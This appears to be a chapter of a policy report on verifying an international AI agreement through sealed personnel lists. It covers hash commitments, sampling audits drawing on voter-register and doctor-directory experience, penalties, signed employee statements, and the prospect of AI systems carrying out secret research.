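Suppose that Ines Novak, the invented researcher from earlier examples, joins a covered project at a defence ministry on 1 June. The ministry writes an entry with her name, identifier, project and start date. It adds a long random number, *r*, and calculates

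*c* = *H*(entry, *r*)

where *H* is the hash function. It sends only the fingerprint *c* to the verification authority, which records that it arrived on 9 June. The ministry keeps the entry and *r*.

In November inspectors notice that Novak has vanished from Lab A and appears nowhere else, so they challenge the ministry's government to account for her. The ministry hands over the entry and *r*. An inspector's computer calculates the fingerprint and compares it with the one from June. If they match, the government declared her on time. It couldn't have written the entry in November, because no new text would produce the old fingerprint.

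The random number *r* prevents a rival from guessing entries. Without it, a rival could calculate the fingerprint of every plausible entry and look for matches. 20,900 known researchers, 365 possible start dates and 100 project names would give about 763 million combinations, which a laptop could try in minutes. If *r* has 128 binary digits, each combination has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible fingerprints.

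Sealed entries need updating like any others. The ministry could send a full set of fingerprints every month, with a new random number for each entry, so that rivals couldn't see which people had stayed. It could also hide its headcount by adding blank entries. If it had 200 staff, it might always send 250 fingerprints, and rivals would learn only that it had no more than 250 people. Fingerprints would also fit the MIRI draft's data-sharing rule, because neither the American nor the Chinese government could read them.

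Cryptography can't show that the list is complete. If the ministry never made an entry for Novak, there is no fingerprint to reveal the omission, and inspectors would discover it only when someone asks about her and the government can't open an entry. The ministry might also claim to have lost the random number, so the agreement should treat any entry the ministry can't open as an omission. An entry that opens correctly could still describe a prohibited project as a permitted one, so inspectors with security clearance would need to interview some of the people whose entries they open.

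### Limiting challenges

If parties could make unlimited challenges, a rival could ask about every researcher it had heard of and reconstruct the whole sealed list. A yearly quota would prevent this, and it needn't be large.

Suppose that 100 former lab staff in one country are unaccounted for and that 30 of them work on an undeclared project. Inspectors who challenged five names at random would have an 84 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 30. With ten names, the chance would be 98 per cent. Inspectors making ten challenges a year would usually pick at least one member of a team this size, while exposing at most ten people with legitimate classified jobs. If the team had only three members, the chance with ten challenges would be 27 per cent.

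The challenged government should have to open a sealed entry, give the person's current whereabouts, or declare that it doesn't know where the person is. If it lied and said it didn't know where Novak was, it would have signed a specific false statement about a named person, which a single colleague, payslip or photograph could disprove.

The government could protect the people whose entries it opens by showing those entries to a small panel of inspectors from countries that both sides accept. The panel would report only whether the entry matched its fingerprint and whether the person was on a permitted project. That would require another exception to the MIRI draft's data-sharing rule, but only for the few entries that inspectors challenge.

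## Checking whether a list is current

All these rules depend on employers and governments reporting changes, and some will report them late or not at all. Inspectors can measure how often that happens only by comparing the list with the people who do the work.

Election monitors check electoral registers in a similar way. NDI's *Building Confidence in the Voter Registration Process* (2001), a guide by an American organisation that supports elections abroad, describes how a civic group in Azerbaijan tested the register in both directions in 2000. Volunteers visited the listed addresses of about 1,500 people picked from the register and found that 30 per cent didn't live there. They also stopped 860 people in the street and found that almost 13 per cent weren't on the register.

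### Sampling from the list and at the workplace

Before an audit, the authority should save a copy of the list so that the employer can't correct it after learning who is in the sample. Inspectors then draw names at random from that copy and ask to meet each person. They confirm the person's identity, project and role, and compare the reported start date with the date the employer opened the person's account.

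Inspectors also need to pick people at the workplace and look for them on the list. They could choose from everyone who enters the building during a random hour. To include remote staff, they could also choose from the accounts that use the project's computers on a random day.

NDI warns that people are much harder to sample than names, because few countries have a nearly complete list of adults. A lab at least has a payroll and access logs. But these records come from the employer and may contain the same mistakes as the list, so inspectors should draw part of their sample from people they meet in person.

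Neither sample can replace the other. In the earlier example of a 100-name list with six stale entries and eight omissions, checking every name on the list would reveal only the stale entries, while checking all 102 people at work would reveal only the omissions.

Recent hires deserve extra attention because a list is most likely to omit them. The volunteers in Azerbaijan looked for people who had turned 18 since the last election, so their 13 per cent figure applies to new voters, not the whole electorate. An AI audit could take half of its workplace sample from people who joined in the past 90 days, as long as it reported their results separately.

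Some tests need only a computer. In Guyana in 1991, monitors found 1,700 sets of names that shared a national identity number. NDI also suggests counting voters by age, because too few young people may mean that officials aren't adding new voters. Inspectors could use start dates in the same way. At the base-case hiring rate, about 10 per cent of entries should have a start date in the past 90 days. If only 2 per cent do, the employer has either slowed its hiring or stopped reporting its recruits.

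The ACE Project, an online reference on elections, recommends auditing the procedures for updating a register as well as its contents. For a personnel list, inspectors could trace ten recent hires from the signed contract to the authority's database to see where delays arise.

### How many people to check

Suppose that 5 per cent of entries are wrong. Each random check then has a 95 per cent chance of finding no error, and the chance that *n* checks all find none is 0.95^*n*. This falls to 5 per cent when

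*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

If inspectors make 59 checks without finding an error, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 5 per cent. The number of checks needed is almost the same for a list of 1,000 people as for one of 50,000. But on a 40-person project, inspectors would have to check 31 people for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of two errors, so they might as well check everyone.

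| To show that the error rate is below | Checks needed if none finds an error | Checks needed if one finds an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Requiring a perfect score is harsh on good employers. A list with errors in only 1 per cent of its entries would fail a 59-check test 45 per cent of the time. If inspectors made 93 checks and allowed one error, the same list would fail 24 per cent of the time.

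An inspector needs one sample to check for stale entries and another to check for omissions, for a total of 118 checks at a large employer. At an hour each, these would take one inspector about three weeks. An audit should count a missing report as an error only after its deadline has passed. Otherwise, an employer that sent complete lists every 90 days, and had no duty to report anything in between, could follow every rule and still fail the audit.

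### What random checks miss

Random checks are good at measuring widespread carelessness but poor at finding a small hidden team. If thirty of the 5,000 covered people at declared sites were missing from the list, 59 workplace checks would have only a 30 per cent chance of including any of them. Inspectors would need about 475 checks to raise the chance to 95 per cent. If the thirty worked at an undeclared site, checks at declared sites would not find them.

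Besides random checks, inspectors should make some checks where they expect problems. They could look for people whose departure reports have no matching arrival, and visit teams whose reports are unusually late. Inspectors must leave these checks out of the calculated error rate, because they would bias it.

### Measures of a list's quality

The authority could publish five figures for each party every quarter.

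| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Stale share | Stale entries as a share of the entries in the random sample |
| Omission share | People missing from the list as a share of the covered people in the workplace sample |
| Median reporting lag | The number of days within which half of all changes reached the authority |
| Unmatched departures | People whose departure an employer reported but whose whereabouts nobody has confirmed by the deadline |
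| Unmatched arrivals | People who came from a covered post, according to their new employer, but whose old employer has reported no departure |

The median lag has to include changes that inspectors discovered themselves. Otherwise, an employer that quickly reported half of its departures and never reported the others would seem punctual.

*A more accurate Medicare Advantage provider directory on the way* (Henry, 2026) describes a new federal law that will soon require American health insurers to publish figures of this kind on the accuracy of their directories of doctors. For AI staff, the authority should publish totals for countries and perhaps large employers, but not for projects, because changes in a small team could identify individuals.

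### When lateness deserves questions

In an invented audit of one quarter, two labs each had 120 changes to report within 10 days. Both reported 12 of them late and had a median lag of six days, so their published figures look the same.

| Team | Changes to report at each lab | Late at Lab C | Late at Lab D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40 | 4 | 1 |
| Testing | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| Computing infrastructure | 30 | 3 | 1 |
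| Algorithms | 20 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 120 | 12 | 12 |

Lab C filed a tenth of every team's reports late, which suggests an overworked personnel office. A reminder is probably enough. At Lab D, nine of the 12 late reports came from the algorithms team. If reports were late at random, a concentration that strong would occur less than once in 300,000 quarters.

That rules out coincidence, but there may still be an innocent explanation. For example, the administrator who files the team's reports may have been ill for a month. Inspectors should ask Lab D for the reason and find out where the nine people are now. If most of them have moved to other projects or to declared employers, inspectors can close the matter. If all nine left in the same week and nobody can confirm where any of them went, inspectors should interview their former colleagues within days.

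### Correction periods and penalties

American doctor directories show the risk of setting deadlines without enforcing them. Like personnel declarations, they list named professionals who often change workplaces. Since 2022, the No Surprises Act has required insurers to verify these directories at least every 90 days and to have a procedure for removing doctors they can't verify.

Haeder and Zhu (2024), in *Persistence of Provider Directory Inaccuracies After the No Surprises Act*, had callers pose as patients to check listings from five insurers in Pennsylvania. About 540 days after finding errors, long enough for six rounds of verification, the callers checked 1,802 of the faulty listings again. Insurers had corrected 13.3 per cent and removed 25 per cent, but 40.3 per cent were still wrong, and the callers couldn't verify the rest.

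Two insurers in the same state, under the same federal law, had removed 14.6 and 51.3 per cent of their faulty listings, so much evidently depends on how hard an insurer tries. Haeder and Zhu doubt that such rules work without enforcement, but they have no comparable figures from before the law, so it may have helped a little.

Audits followed only by warnings don't seem to have worked well either. Medicare Rights Center (2017), an American advocacy group, reported that a government review of 54 organisations offering private Medicare plans had found errors in around 45 per cent of the locations in their directories. After a later audit, the government sent 40 notices and warning letters but imposed no fines, and the group complained of a "lack of progress". AIR (2026), an American research institute, reports that the last published audit ended in July 2018 and describes enforcement as inconsistent.

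Guyana had much better results. When monitors couldn't find over 30 per cent of the people they had picked from the register in 1991, the election commission postponed the elections and revised the register extensively. A year later, the share they couldn't find was 3.7 per cent. Officials couldn't hold a credible election until they had fixed the register, which gave them a much stronger reason to act than a warning letter would. But they also had a year to do the work, so pressure can't explain all of the improvement.

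None of this evidence isolates the effect of fines. In a law review article on directory errors, Burman argues for regular enforcement, consistent fines and as many enforcers as possible. A California bill, *CA AB280*, would set yearly accuracy targets that rise to 95 per cent by July 2029, with penalties for insurers that miss them.

An AI agreement could give an employer 10 days after an audit to correct the errors, but the original result would still count. If the employer's omission share exceeded 5 per cent, it would have to send complete lists every month and undergo a second audit within 90 days. If it failed that audit too, the national agency would fine it.

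The verification authority can't fine a government, but it can publish the results, audit that country more often and tell the other parties that it no longer trusts the list. The figures should trigger these steps automatically, because an official who has to decide each time whether to embarrass a powerful government may keep putting it off.

### Statements signed by several employees

In the United States, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has proposed making insurers attest that their directory data are accurate. Such an attestation gives the authority someone to hold responsible, but a senior manager who signs it may know few of the people on the list. The statements by five or more employees that Scher proposes would be more useful if the signers also confirmed that the list included everyone they worked with on covered projects.

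The authority should choose who signs. If 5 per cent of a lab's staff know about a colleague who is missing from the list, five employees chosen at random would have a 23 per cent chance of including someone who knows. The chance would be much higher if inspectors chose five people from the missing colleague's own project.

Employees must be able to refuse privately to sign for a list, since an honest person who refuses gives inspectors valuable information and may be taking a serious risk. Criminal penalties for false statements should apply only to people who knowingly lie. Otherwise, staff would be afraid to sign for a list they can't fully check. Scher notes that outreach to researchers would strengthen these statements.

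### What a current list proves

Even a list that passes every audit shows only where known experts work, so thirty people could hold exactly the posts listed for them and still spend their days on prohibited research.

Inspectors need other evidence, such as interviews and the employer's records, to learn about the work itself. Scher suggests requiring high-risk organisations to keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of computer use, and to show selected records to inspectors on request. Scher also thinks automated methods, such as AI systems that review code for signs of prohibited research, would be the best way to monitor declared organisations. A current list would help inspectors choose whose records to request and whom to interview.

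### If AI systems do the research

Scher expects that AI systems will probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project now needs both experts and computing power, but Scher argues that once AI systems are capable enough, "only compute is needed". A government could then run many copies of a capable model in a hidden data centre without removing any well-known researcher from a declared lab, so no departure would alert inspectors.

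Recent evidence makes this a near-term concern. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and learn from the results on eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. A separate AI system wrote and ran the code in every attempt, so programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. They recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

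The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

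These experiments would also be hard to find through a chip register. Each attempt used one H100 for at most 40 hours, far below the MIRI draft's threshold. Running the AI models also takes computing power, which Jaffe and Sherburn bought as a service. A company selling this service could watch for prohibited research, but a state with its own copy of a capable model wouldn't need the service.

TasteVal doesn't show that AI can replace a whole research team. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and, in the main test, gave the models a clear score to improve. When they withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although the sample was too small for the drop to be statistically significant. Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The people who made the strongest attempts measured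 how much results varied by chance, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check this.

Neither the models nor the human experts produced a submission with a component that was new to the research literature, so the models' failure to produce one is weaker evidence of a human advantage than it seems.

Models also seem to be worse than people at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. However, the test measures agreement with human preferences, and nobody knows whether the preferred proposals would have produced better results.

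### Why people would still matter

Even if AI systems did all the experiments, people would still decide to start a secret project, pay for its chips and control access to its models. The definition of a covered person should therefore include anyone, researcher or not, who can start large numbers of AI research agents or approve their computing budget. This would keep the list useful for choosing whom to interview, but many of these people would be managers and data-centre staff unknown to outsiders, so inspectors would be much less likely to notice if they disappeared.

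People can also report violations. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that whistleblower programmes and interviews were likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. But Baker and colleagues describe the problem of small, loyal teams, and automation could make it worse by greatly reducing the number of accomplices a violator needs.

If each member of a secret project has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 79 per cent with thirty members and 14 per cent with three.

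Better incentives could make up for some of that loss. Scher bases the idea on an American programme that rewards people who report financial crimes with 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. If such measures raised each person's yearly chance of reporting from 5 to 20 per cent, the chance that someone would expose a three-person project within a year would rise from 14 to 49 per cent.
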